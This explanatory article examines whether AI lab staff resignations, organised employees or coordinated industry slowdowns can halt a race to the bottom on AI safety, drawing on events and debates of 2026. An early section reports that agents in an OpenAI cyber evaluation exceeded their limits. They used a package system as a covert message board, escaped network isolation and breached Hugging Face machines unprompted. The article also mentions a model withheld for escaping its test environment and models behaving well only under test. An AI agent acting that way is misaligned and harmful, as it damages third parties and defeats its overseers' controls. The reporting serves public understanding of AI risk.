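# Can AI companies or their employees stop a race to the bottom on safety? Mass resignation, organised staff and joint slowdowns

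## The race among AI companies and the proposals to slow it

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In 2026, researchers and some chief executives at several of these companies publicly warned that the technology was improving faster than anyone was learning to control it. Several added that a single company could do little because its rivals would carry on. Some researchers resigned over this and others began to organise at work, while the chief executives called for a slowdown that would bind everybody. Some people in the industry and in government do not think there is a problem to solve.

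### What the companies compete for

In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers led by Dario Amodei left to found Anthropic because they doubted that OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, was on a safe path, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The two companies have competed closely since Anthropic launched Claude in early 2023. The technology blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought that the two dominated the frontier and that others would find it hard to catch up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, was less sure. He thought new models from Google and Meta might make those two stronger competitors, but that it was too early to judge.

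The most capable model matters partly because many of these researchers believe that whoever builds the most powerful systems will shape what follows. It also brings customers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about fourteen times the figure for a year earlier, and that its revenue for the third quarter alone was slightly higher than for the first two combined. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut them again.

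Training and running the models takes enormous amounts of computing power, so the companies also compete for capital. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. To meet these commitments, Anthropic has to keep growing, and it seems unlikely to do so without improving its product. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI hurried to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic's shares went on sale.

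The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, on Astral Codex Ten, that good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable. Rob Wiblin argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear what their own employees think of them, because a lab whose staff come to see it as the villain will struggle to keep them and to hire more.

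### How competition could erode safety

A race to the bottom is competition in which each company cuts safety work or releases models sooner because it expects its rivals to do the same, leaving all of them worse off than if they had all held back. Testing a finished model for dangerous behaviour takes time, and a rival may release its own model and take the customers while the tests run. So the company shortens the tests, or runs them in full but leaves less time to fix the problems they reveal. Studying why a model misbehaves also takes staff who could be building the next model and computing power that could go into a product to sell. This can happen without anyone deciding that safety is unimportant, because each manager is responding to what rivals are about to do.

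In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt the development of its models if it failed to control their risks. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* described the pledge as a core safety commitment. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and leave it less safe overall.

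A company that drops a safety promise can still run safety tests, and the companies have sometimes accepted delay despite competitive pressure. Anthropic said in April that it was withholding a model called Mythos because it could escape its testing environment, and OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also push companies toward responsible practices. He describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He also grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and he admits a tension in his own strategy, since a company at the front sets a stronger example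 but also speeds up the field.

### Why each company waits for the others

AI companies face a collective action problem, in which every member of a group would gain if all of them acted, but each has reason not to act alone. If a company expects its rival to keep going, stopping would lose it customers, investors and probably some staff, and somebody else would still build the dangerous system, perhaps a little later. If it expects the rival to stop, it would gain a lead by carrying on. As a result, neither company slows down, even though both may sincerely prefer that both do.

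The companies' public statements fit this description fairly well. Four months after dropping its own pledge to halt, Anthropic called for the industry to have an "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Altman told employees in September that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, The Irish Times reported. When Amodei set out a plan for pacing, his word for deliberately setting the speed of frontier development, Anthropic acted alone only in admitting outside evaluators, while the limits on speed had to wait for the other companies.

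AI companies can end up in a race without being greedy. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has worked at both companies, said that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but "believe no one else will act responsibly", and so feel they must build the technology themselves. A company that thinks it is the most careful has a moral as well as a commercial reason to stay ahead. If two companies both think this, they race each other, and each believes it is right to do so.

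An agreement would remove the difficulty if the companies could make one and trust it. They fear that competition law forbids them to agree on a pause. Chinese start-ups have produced competitive models, so a pact among American companies might hand over their lead (the gap between one developer and the next, usually stated in months). A company also cannot easily check whether its rival is keeping its word. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) therefore puts embedded evaluators first. These are outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's.

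### Alignment and recursive self-improvement

Much of the safety work at stake is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Alignment is distinct from misuse, where a system does what a person with bad aims asks of it. Alignment is difficult because developers train a model on examples and rewards rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and the model may learn something other than what they intended.

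The year's most discussed failure of this kind happened at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards and behind controls that should have kept them off the internet. The models worked as agents, programs that take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes the steps they took, based on OpenAI's technical report. The agents coordinated by using an internal system for managing software packages as a message board. They got onto the internet and found publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Using these and some weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, they ran code on 41 of the machines that process its datasets and downloaded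 four private code repositories.

METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 700 agents in the attack and about 1,200 on the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were looking for a way past the test, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called their actions misaligned with the tasks it had assigned.

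Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, about two weeks earlier, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Staff can misjudge an alarm even at a company with no rivals, so the incident is better evidence that these systems are hard to control than that racing makes them harder to control. Amodei concedes that the damage was small, but worries about the same behaviour in more capable systems. He wrote in September that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

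His short timescale rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress may speed itself up. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies. By September he believed that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. AI systems were not yet designing and training the next generation with little human involvement, though industry leaders said that this was close.

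Those who raise the alarm say that alignment researchers need time to study a model, find its faults and fix them before the next model replaces it. If the gaps between generations shrink and alignment research does not speed up to match, researchers will have less time to find faults even as the faults become more dangerous. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, considers the risk from present models low. He fears that recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence. The Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reported him as saying that Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for such a system and is not on track to have one. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, which is one informed person's judgement rather than a measurement.

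Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the systems they feared. Alexander thinks researchers have a deadline for using any leverage they have over their employers, because AI could begin to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, and they would lose that leverage when they lost their jobs.

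### From July to November 2026

- 11–21 July: OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, by OpenAI's account; METR's count of the attack runs to six days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* noted. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and announced its part in the affair on 21 July. Its technical report and METR's review followed on 26 August.
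- End of July: more than 1,000 people who work in the technology industry, Amodei among them, signed an open letter that asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown.
- 8 September: Coxon announced on the social platform X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry, and accused both his former employers of "gambling with our lives". (His posts carry the date 9 September in some time zones.)
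- 12 September: Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support, and President Trump refused a slowdown.
- October: David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and criticised the company's safety culture. OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of leaking information, an accusation that Alexander later said seemed to be false.
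- 2 November: the argument over quitting had by now acquired its own vocabulary. Alexander had coined SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", to label a view he opposes: that companies should stop and concerned staff should quit whatever rivals do. He feared that it would spoil what he calls Plan C, in which safety-minded companies use a lead over rivals for alignment research if Plan A, a negotiated global pause, fails. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answered him on behalf of the quitters.
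- 19 November: Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange, after a sale and private placement that raised more than $107 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) called it the first frontier AI company to go public, although Google and Meta have long traded as broader businesses. The co-founders keep 50.1% of the vote and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so the new shareholders could not outvote them over a decision to slow down.

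### Five positions

Coxon and Mowshowitz think that people who believe they are helping to build something that could kill everyone should stop and say publicly why. Alexander thinks that many concerned researchers do more good by staying at a company that takes safety seriously, where they can use any lead it has over its rivals. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced in September, wants those who stay to act together and hold their employers to their safety commitments. Amodei wants the companies to slow down jointly, with outside evaluators to check on them and governments to make the agreement possible. Others want no slowdown, either because they dismiss the talk of extinction or because, like Trump, they want to win the race. Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* quotes Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia calling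 such talk "complete nonsense".

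## The case for leaving and saying why

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who studied mathematics, spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data before its developers refine its behaviour. This is capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful rather than safer. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays his interview with the Wall Street Journal, he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety seriously. He found its efforts sincere but resigned after four months. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that he was leaving the industry.

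### Coxon's reasons

Coxon gave his reasons in a series of posts on X, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed at length in Turkish. He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources. He said the people building them sincerely believe that the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He expected readers to take this for marketing, but said that many executives and senior researchers play down their fears to the press and voice them in private.

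Outsiders could not easily check a claim about private conversations, but two current Anthropic employees backed it. Evan Hubinger did so with his estimate of more than 10%. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees are the more concerned ones. Nolan also cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. It seems, then, that many people in the field see a real chance of catastrophe. Coxon's wording does not imply that they think it likely, and Anthropic probably attracts people who worry more than most.

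Coxon thinks many people at OpenAI carry on because they have not really absorbed what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, he thinks, but they carry on because they distrust their rivals and want to get there first. He calls this an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack (an office messaging program). He argues that anyone who means to rush through alignment should be extraordinarily confident that there is no better option.

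He also doubts that a private company could do the job well even if it tried. He told the Wall Street Journal that companies competing with each other and with rising Chinese firms will inevitably compromise on safety. He thinks no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks unless governments intervene or the whole industry slows down together. Yet he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He objected to what he expects to happen next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes felt to him like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helps people at the company justify pushing ahead. His charge that neither company acts responsibly is therefore mostly a forecast, along with a judgement that the whole undertaking is reckless.

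Coxon is fairly hopeful about agreements between American labs, which he thinks the Hugging Face attack made more feasible. He is less hopeful about avoiding a global race, and suggests this may take costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He closed by asking researchers at the labs whether they would keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different terms. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) described this as a call on other staff to rethink their work. Researchers could rethink their work and make demands without resigning, so Coxon was asking his colleagues to take a milder step than he had taken.

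### O'Callahan's resignation and the 2023 appeal

Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google on 25 September. He improved chip-design tools rather than building AI models, but his Google DeepMind team was working on a new generation of chips that would make AI much faster and cheaper. He thought AI was already progressing too fast. According to Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'*, he called the companies' pursuit of superintelligence "inherently irresponsible". He did not think disaster was certain, but found it very alarming that the risk was real at all. He had considered moving to a Google project that would not speed up AI, but judged this practically impossible.

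He had also considered whether he could do some good from inside Google. Infobae's *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026) quotes him as concluding that the effect did not look significant, and that he could also try to influence events from outside. Financial Express names several others who had recently left over similar concerns, including Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind and Joe Benton and Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic.

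The call for lab staff to quit predates all of these departures. In 2023 a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, urged employees of Anthropic, Google, Baidu, Microsoft, Meta and other companies to quit that day. The writer told them that they could see through their employers' talk of a glorious future, and that their consciences would not forgive them if they stayed. Some readers were irritated because the writer assumed that anyone who disagreed was deceiving themselves. When one of them objected that quitting would achieve little, the writer proposed a strike and a union.

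### What SURA means

Scott Alexander calls this family of views SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Under his definition, which Mowshowitz quotes in full, a company that takes the danger of misaligned AI seriously must stop even if it expects the race to go on without it. An employee who takes the danger seriously should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their employer is better than its rivals. A country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries do not. Alexander adds that people who hold this view have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

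This definition comes from an opponent, and it does not fit either of the autumn's two best-known leavers well. Coxon hopes for pacing agreements, which are not unilateral, and O'Callahan weighed the good he could do by staying before he decided to go. Mowshowitz does not defend the strictest version either. He grants that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, Alexander's fallback. He expects reasonable forms to help even that fallback, though he admits the direction of the effect is unclear.

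People who favour leaving tend to give several reasons together. A researcher might refuse to take part in work that could kill everyone, want to withhold their labour from the race, or hope to give the public a warning it will believe. These reasons depend on different facts, so one can be wrong even if the others are right.

### Refusing to take part

Mowshowitz thinks that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He says he is not a deontologist, someone who believes that some acts are wrong whatever their results, but that building such a thing looks evil to him by that standard.

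This argument is attractive because it does not depend on anyone else leaving. If helping is wrong, it is still wrong when someone else would take the job. The argument does require a substantial chance of catastrophe, so people who dismiss the risk of extinction can ignore it. But the size of the risk cannot fully explain why some people leave and others stay, since Hubinger puts it above 10% and has stayed.

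They differ over what counts as a very good reason. Suppose Alexander is right, and a particular researcher does lower the danger by staying at a careful company. A strict deontologist would still tell her to leave, and would have to accept that her leaving makes everyone slightly less safe. Mowshowitz's default allows an exception, so he could accept her staying if she had real grounds for thinking it lowered the danger. He and Alexander would then disagree about how often such grounds exist, which is a question of fact.

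The argument also requires that the person's job count as taking part. Coxon's plainly did, but the case is less clear for someone who studies why models deceive their users. Some advocates of leaving answer that safety work on present models mostly helps a company release stronger ones sooner, which leaves less time for slower research. An alignment researcher whose project has that effect is taking part too, but the accusation looks unfair if the project would help people control a much more capable system.

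### Taking labour out of the race

A company with fewer researchers should make slower progress, other things being equal. How much slower depends on replaceability, meaning how much of the departing person's work a successor, colleagues or AI systems would do anyway. In an invented example, one researcher accounts for a thousandth of a company's progress, and her successor is four fifths as good. Her departure then slows the company's progress by one part in 5,000, or less than two hours over a year.

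O'Callahan reasoned this way. He wrote that millions of people contribute to speeding up AI, so the effect of one person slowing down would be minimal, though not zero, and that some of his skills were rare. The effect also depends on what the person does next. A researcher who moves to a rival does nothing to slow the race. O'Callahan left the field's largest employers but planned to study how AI agents find faults in code and whether better tools would help them. If his tools make the agents more effective, he may offset some of the effect of his leaving.

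The 2023 appeal claimed far more, telling its readers that the disaster would not happen if they quit, which could not be true of any one reader. A critic replied at the time that whoever replaced a worried researcher would probably be almost as good at the research and care much less about the danger, so humanity would do better if the worried researcher stayed. Alexander objects to quitting on similar grounds. This argument is persuasive about people who leave one at a time, but weaker if several hundred leave in the same month, because a company would run short of qualified replacements. Even then, AI systems might do enough of the research to make up for them.

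### Giving a warning that people believe

AI companies benefit from describing their products as powerful, and many people suspect that warnings of extinction are a way of boasting. A resignation can answer that suspicion if the employee gives up a lot of money by leaving. Economists call an act a costly signal when it would not be worthwhile for someone who didn't mean it. Anyone can issue a warning, but it is mainly people who believe it who would give up a fortune over it.

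Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, or become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills, who noted that earlier leavers from other labs had served for years and had presumably kept their shares. Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, so a sceptic could say that he continued to profit from the industry, or even that he gained by embarrassing OpenAI's main competitor. In November Mowshowitz noted that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. This must largely mean the OpenAI shares, as he had none from Anthropic, and it removes most of that objection.

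The signal works only if the public can see what the leaver gave up and believes that they gained nothing to offset it, such as fame or a better job. The leaver must also have been in a position to know something. Three years of pretraining work at two leading labs meets that condition better than most jobs would. But giving something up to resign is evidence only of sincerity. People have given up a great deal for beliefs that turned out to be wrong, and Coxon's forfeited shares don't show whether alignment is as hard as he thinks.

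Mowshowitz thinks it is difficult to say what Coxon said and keep one's job, because AI companies discourage current employees from talking about extinction, mainly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. He points out that a set of interviews about extinction by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk, came mostly from former staff. He also takes the discouragement as evidence against the marketing theory, since a company that wanted to spread such fears would not silence its own experts. The pressure is not absolute, since Hubinger and Marks spoke while employed, but they did so only after Coxon had gone first and his post had drawn more than 150 million views within about two days, by Fortune's count (2026).

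Another advantage of leaving as a signal is that anyone can verify it. A researcher who stays and promises to do only harmless work may be sincere, but nobody outside the company can tell.

### How a mass resignation might work

If single departures remove little labour, and each new one is less newsworthy than the last, people who favour leaving have a reason to want many departures at once. But someone who would leave with 200 others may be unwilling to leave alone. A conditional resignation pledge would address this, in which every signer promises to resign on a set date if, say, 200 people have signed by then. If only 150 sign, the pledge lapses and they all keep their jobs.

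A resignation pledge needs a threshold high enough to hurt the company but low enough to reach. Twenty signatures are easy to collect, but a company could absorb the loss. Losing two thousand people would be very hard to absorb, but that many may never sign. Fifty people who run the largest training runs could hurt a company more by leaving than 500 in sales, so a sensible pledge might set separate thresholds for different kinds of work.

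Secrecy matters until enough people have signed. An employer who saw the list early could dismiss the signers, move them to unimportant projects or offer the key ones more money to stay. Somebody trustworthy would have to hold the names, check that each signer works where they claim to, and reveal nothing until the threshold is met. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes secure AI systems that would let people share sensitive information with a trusted intermediary without fear of wider disclosure. The sketch does not concern resignations, but signers would need the same protection. Researchers who fear AI might hesitate to give their names to an AI system, but a law firm could probably do the job instead.

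Leavers would also need money. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, put OpenAI's staff at about 4,000. A fund would need $600 million to replace that average for a tenth of them. A smaller fund could cover rent, visas and health insurance for people who are not yet rich. This may be the better design anyway, because if donors fully compensated every leaver, leaving would cost nothing and the public would have less reason to take it as proof of conviction.

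Signers would want a lawyer to read their contracts before they spoke publicly. In a statement in *Habryka’s Shortform Feed*, a LessWrong discussion thread, Anthropic said it used to include non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of the company, in its severance agreements by default. It said it was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raise safety concerns. It also said critics had never risked losing vested equity. That is some comfort to long-serving staff, but people in Coxon's position lose their unvested shares simply by leaving.

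A pledge at a single company could backfire. Anthropic's staff seem to be the most worried, so they might well sign first, and the pledge could mainly weaken the company that takes the danger most seriously while its rivals carried on. To avoid this, the pledge could take effect only when enough people at each of several labs had signed.

The signers would also have to promise not to join or found a competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety and started a company that became another leader in the race. When most of OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023 to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, they had an offer of jobs at Microsoft, so they were threatening to continue the work elsewhere. It is hard to imagine a court forcing anyone to honour a promise to resign. A promise to stay out of the industry might not be much easier to enforce, so signers would mostly be relying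 on each other's word.

No conditional resignation pledge among AI staff had become public by November 2026. One could exist in secret, since a well-designed pledge would stay hidden until it took effect. The closest public equivalent is the July letter, which more than 1,300 frontier lab employees signed, by Nolan's count. Many employees were willing to give their names, but resigning is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter.

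### Why the first few people matter

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how crowds form that helps explain when a wave of resignations would grow and when it would stall. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to resignations.

If 100 researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 for how many colleagues must resign before they do, the person with threshold 0 resigns without waiting for anybody. The person with threshold 1 follows. That makes two departures, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have left. But if the person with threshold 1 were slightly more cautious and had threshold 2 instead, only the first person would resign, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two departures.

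The two groups are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51. Yet an observer would probably conclude that staff at the first company were in revolt and that the second had one unusual employee. A lone resignation is therefore poor evidence that colleagues are content, and opinion surveys of staff may not predict what they will do.

This also means that early, visible departures can matter far more than the labour they remove. In the stalled group, one more person resigning without waiting for others would bring the total to two. The two people with threshold 2 would then leave, and everyone else would follow. If that extra person left quietly and cited family reasons, the others would stay, because they have to know that a departure is a protest before they count it. Anyone with limited money to support people who resign might do best to spend it on the second and third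 to leave, who take nearly as much risk as the first and get less attention.

A pledge could also get the stalled group to leave. Suppose it takes effect at 50 signatures. Exactly 50 researchers have thresholds of 49 or less, so each of them is willing to go if 49 others do. They sign, the pledge takes effect and they leave together, so nobody has to go second. The person with threshold 50 then follows, then the person with threshold 51, and so on to the end. The organisers could publish the running total without the names, so that undecided researchers could see it grow.

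Real thresholds depend on who has left as well as how many, and a company can raise everybody's threshold with a pay rise or a concession. Some people may even become less likely to leave because they feel a colleague's resignation has made the point for them. Mowshowitz described O'Callahan's departure as part of a continuing "preference cascade", in which people reveal views they had kept to themselves once others have done so. O'Callahan, however, wrote that he had chosen the date some time before because of a long-planned backpacking trip, and that it had nothing to do with the recent run of viral resignations.

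## The case for staying at a safety-minded company

Scott Alexander would rather that many of the people tempted to join such a cascade kept their jobs. He explained why in *Against SURA*, which he posted on LessWrong around the end of October 2026. Mowshowitz summarised the essay's claims before attacking them, and Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, described the plan at its centre. Their accounts, together with a later reply by Alexander, give roughly this argument:

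1. The best outcome is Plan A, a negotiated global pause, and people who fear AI should work for it.
2. Plan A will probably fail.
3. If it fails, the outcome depends on which companies are ahead and how much they care about alignment. A large part of humanity's chance of survival therefore lies in Plan C, in which careful companies use a lead over the others to make AI safe.
4. If worried researchers quit and worried companies stop while the rest carry on, the lead passes to companies that worry less.
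5. Urging everyone to quit or stop therefore damages Plan C.
6. So people should pursue Plan A in ways that leave Plan C intact.

Plan A needs a worried public, informed politicians and technology for checking that nobody is cheating, while Plan C needs companies full of people who take alignment seriously. A researcher who resigns with a public warning may help Plan A but weaken Plan C. Alexander thinks that SURA makes even Plan A less likely. One plausible reason is that the companies left at the front would be those that lobby hardest against a pause.

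The argument for staying is stronger when Plan C is more likely to work, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a global pause has a 20% chance of happening and would certainly save everyone, and that without a pause Plan C has a 50% chance of working. Humanity's overall chance of survival is then 60%. If a campaign for quitting weakens the careful companies and cuts Plan C's chance to 40%, it must raise the chance of a pause from 20% to about 33% to break even. Now suppose alignment is so hard that Plan C has only a 10% chance of working, and the campaign cuts this by the same fifth, to 8%. The campaign then breaks even by raising the chance of a pause to about 22%.

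People who think alignment is nearly hopeless in a race therefore have little to lose by telling everyone to quit. Alexander lists that belief among the assumptions that could make SURA sensible. Mowshowitz doesn't fully share it, and he calls the importance of Plan C Alexander's strongest point, but he doubts that a few departures would harm Plan C. He also thinks the world should prepare for both plans without every person having to do so, so some could leave and campaign while others stayed. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) objects that Alexander attacked a strawman, since a company could pause and then resume if its rivals did not join.

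### How Plan C would work

In Buterin's account, the "alignment-pilled" companies, those persuaded that alignment is a grave problem, first race to widen their lead over the others as far as they can. When AI is about to become superintelligent and really dangerous, they agree to pause, or one company pauses alone if it is the only one in front. They put all their effort into making one AI safe, then release it "at the last possible moment", a phrase Buterin quotes from Alexander, before less careful companies overtake them.

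How long a company can pause without losing its lead depends on who pauses with it. A careful company might be five months ahead of its nearest careless rival but only two weeks ahead of another careful company. If it pauses alone, it has two weeks before the other careful company overtakes it. If the two pause together, they have most of the five months. Plan C therefore needs cooperation too, even though it is the fallback for when wider cooperation has failed.

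A safe AI would not by itself stop a rival from finishing an unsafe one the following week. Supporters might hope it would strengthen computer defences, help governments find dangerous projects, or solve alignment well enough for rivals to use the solution. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers a more drastic plan from Anthropic's behaviour, which is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and spend its lead on alignment research. On this reading, Anthropic would then complete an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors very rapidly, and gamble on a "pivotal act", which usually means a single step decisive enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. A company able to take such a step would have enormous power over everybody else, even if its AI did exactly what the company wanted.

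Anthropic doesn't describe its strategy that way. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz distinguishes Amodei's "race to the top" from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. So a researcher who stays at Anthropic because she believes in Plan C is partly guessing what her employer would do at the decisive moment.

### Influence from inside

Someone who doubts Plan C might still have reasons to stay, such as access to the best models. According to *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an older outline, Anthropic's leaders believe that nobody can solve alignment for artificial general intelligence separately from developing it. Researchers have no good theory of how these systems work, so they learn most by running experiments on current ones. Weaker models may also lack some faults. For example, a model cannot behave well only during tests if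 it cannot tell when someone is testing it.

This is a good reason for safety researchers to want access to the most capable models, but a weaker reason for a safety-minded company to build them itself. Companies could give outsiders more access, and a company can study an advanced model without being first. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for saying "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz says Amodei has since admitted that a company can set an example from second place. Plan C is more demanding, because a company in second place has no lead to give up.

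Anthropic has influenced its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle the risks of more powerful models, prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks. California and New York then wrote the idea into law, as Mowshowitz acknowledges in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. An outside critic would have struggled to have this influence. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, but believes the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices.

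Less cautious competitors can also influence a safety-minded company. Anthropic's revised policy no longer commits it to withholding a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has released one first. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Mowshowitz also cautions that some recruits who tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice may say so because they want to seem a good cultural fit, although he thinks the effect is usually good.

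Individual employees may also have influence. Wiblin thinks that attempts to hold AI companies to account, including loud objections from staff, have achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort, partly because many people at these companies want to do the right thing. He expects such pressure to matter more as events speed up, because there will often be no time to wait for legislation.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, though they would have been the most effective at complaining. If the fifty most worried researchers left Anthropic, the remaining staff would probably raise fewer objections to the next risky decision. But Hirschman also argued that managers take complaints more seriously from people who might leave, so a researcher who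 has decided to stay whatever happens has given up some of her influence. She would do better to decide in advance what would make her leave, and perhaps to tell her manager. Alexander himself wants employees to have more bargaining power and has proposed that they unionise.

Governments also listen to successful companies, and CA23 counts this among the better arguments for Anthropic's approach. Amodei cites his company's part in SB 53, California's AI safety law, and its support for controls on chip exports. Yet Wiblin was disappointed by a draft federal bill that Anthropic had quietly circulated. The bill would have let the government stop a company training a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and a judge in Washington accepted it. The order would have expired after 45 days. The bill would also have barred states from requiring companies to publish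 safety plans or report incidents. In November Amodei proposed that a regulator should be able to ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Employees who stay because the company can influence policy don't necessarily get a say in how it uses that influence.

### "We are the good guys"

Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had admired Alexander since he was a teenager. He compares Plan C with a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he finds openly domineering and jingoistic. Alexander's version sounds wise and reluctant by comparison, but Buterin thinks the two are the same in practice. In both, "we are the good guys", so we should build powerful AI quickly, before the bad guys become dangerous.

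Buterin bases his objection on an idea from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because, under good conditions, it works better for people who are right. Violence is a symmetric weapon, since it works just as well for people who are wrong. Racing looks symmetric too, because a reckless company that sincerely considers itself responsible can follow Plan C as easily as a careful one, and its computers run just as fast. Buterin suspects that both sides in an ordinary conflict have equally good grounds for thinking themselves right, so he wants people to act in ways that would still be good if everybody acted like that.

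Some of Anthropic's staff seem to reason as Buterin describes. In a Washington Post article cited by *The Week*, a former employee said that many colleagues believe they are building AI for the benefit of all humanity, and therefore think it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power.

Plan C differs from simple racing because it includes a pause at the end. Until that pause, rivals see a company that buys chips, hires researchers and releases stronger models, and they would be rash to slow down just because it privately intends to stop later. A careful company that follows Plan C could therefore speed up the race and make Plan A harder to negotiate.

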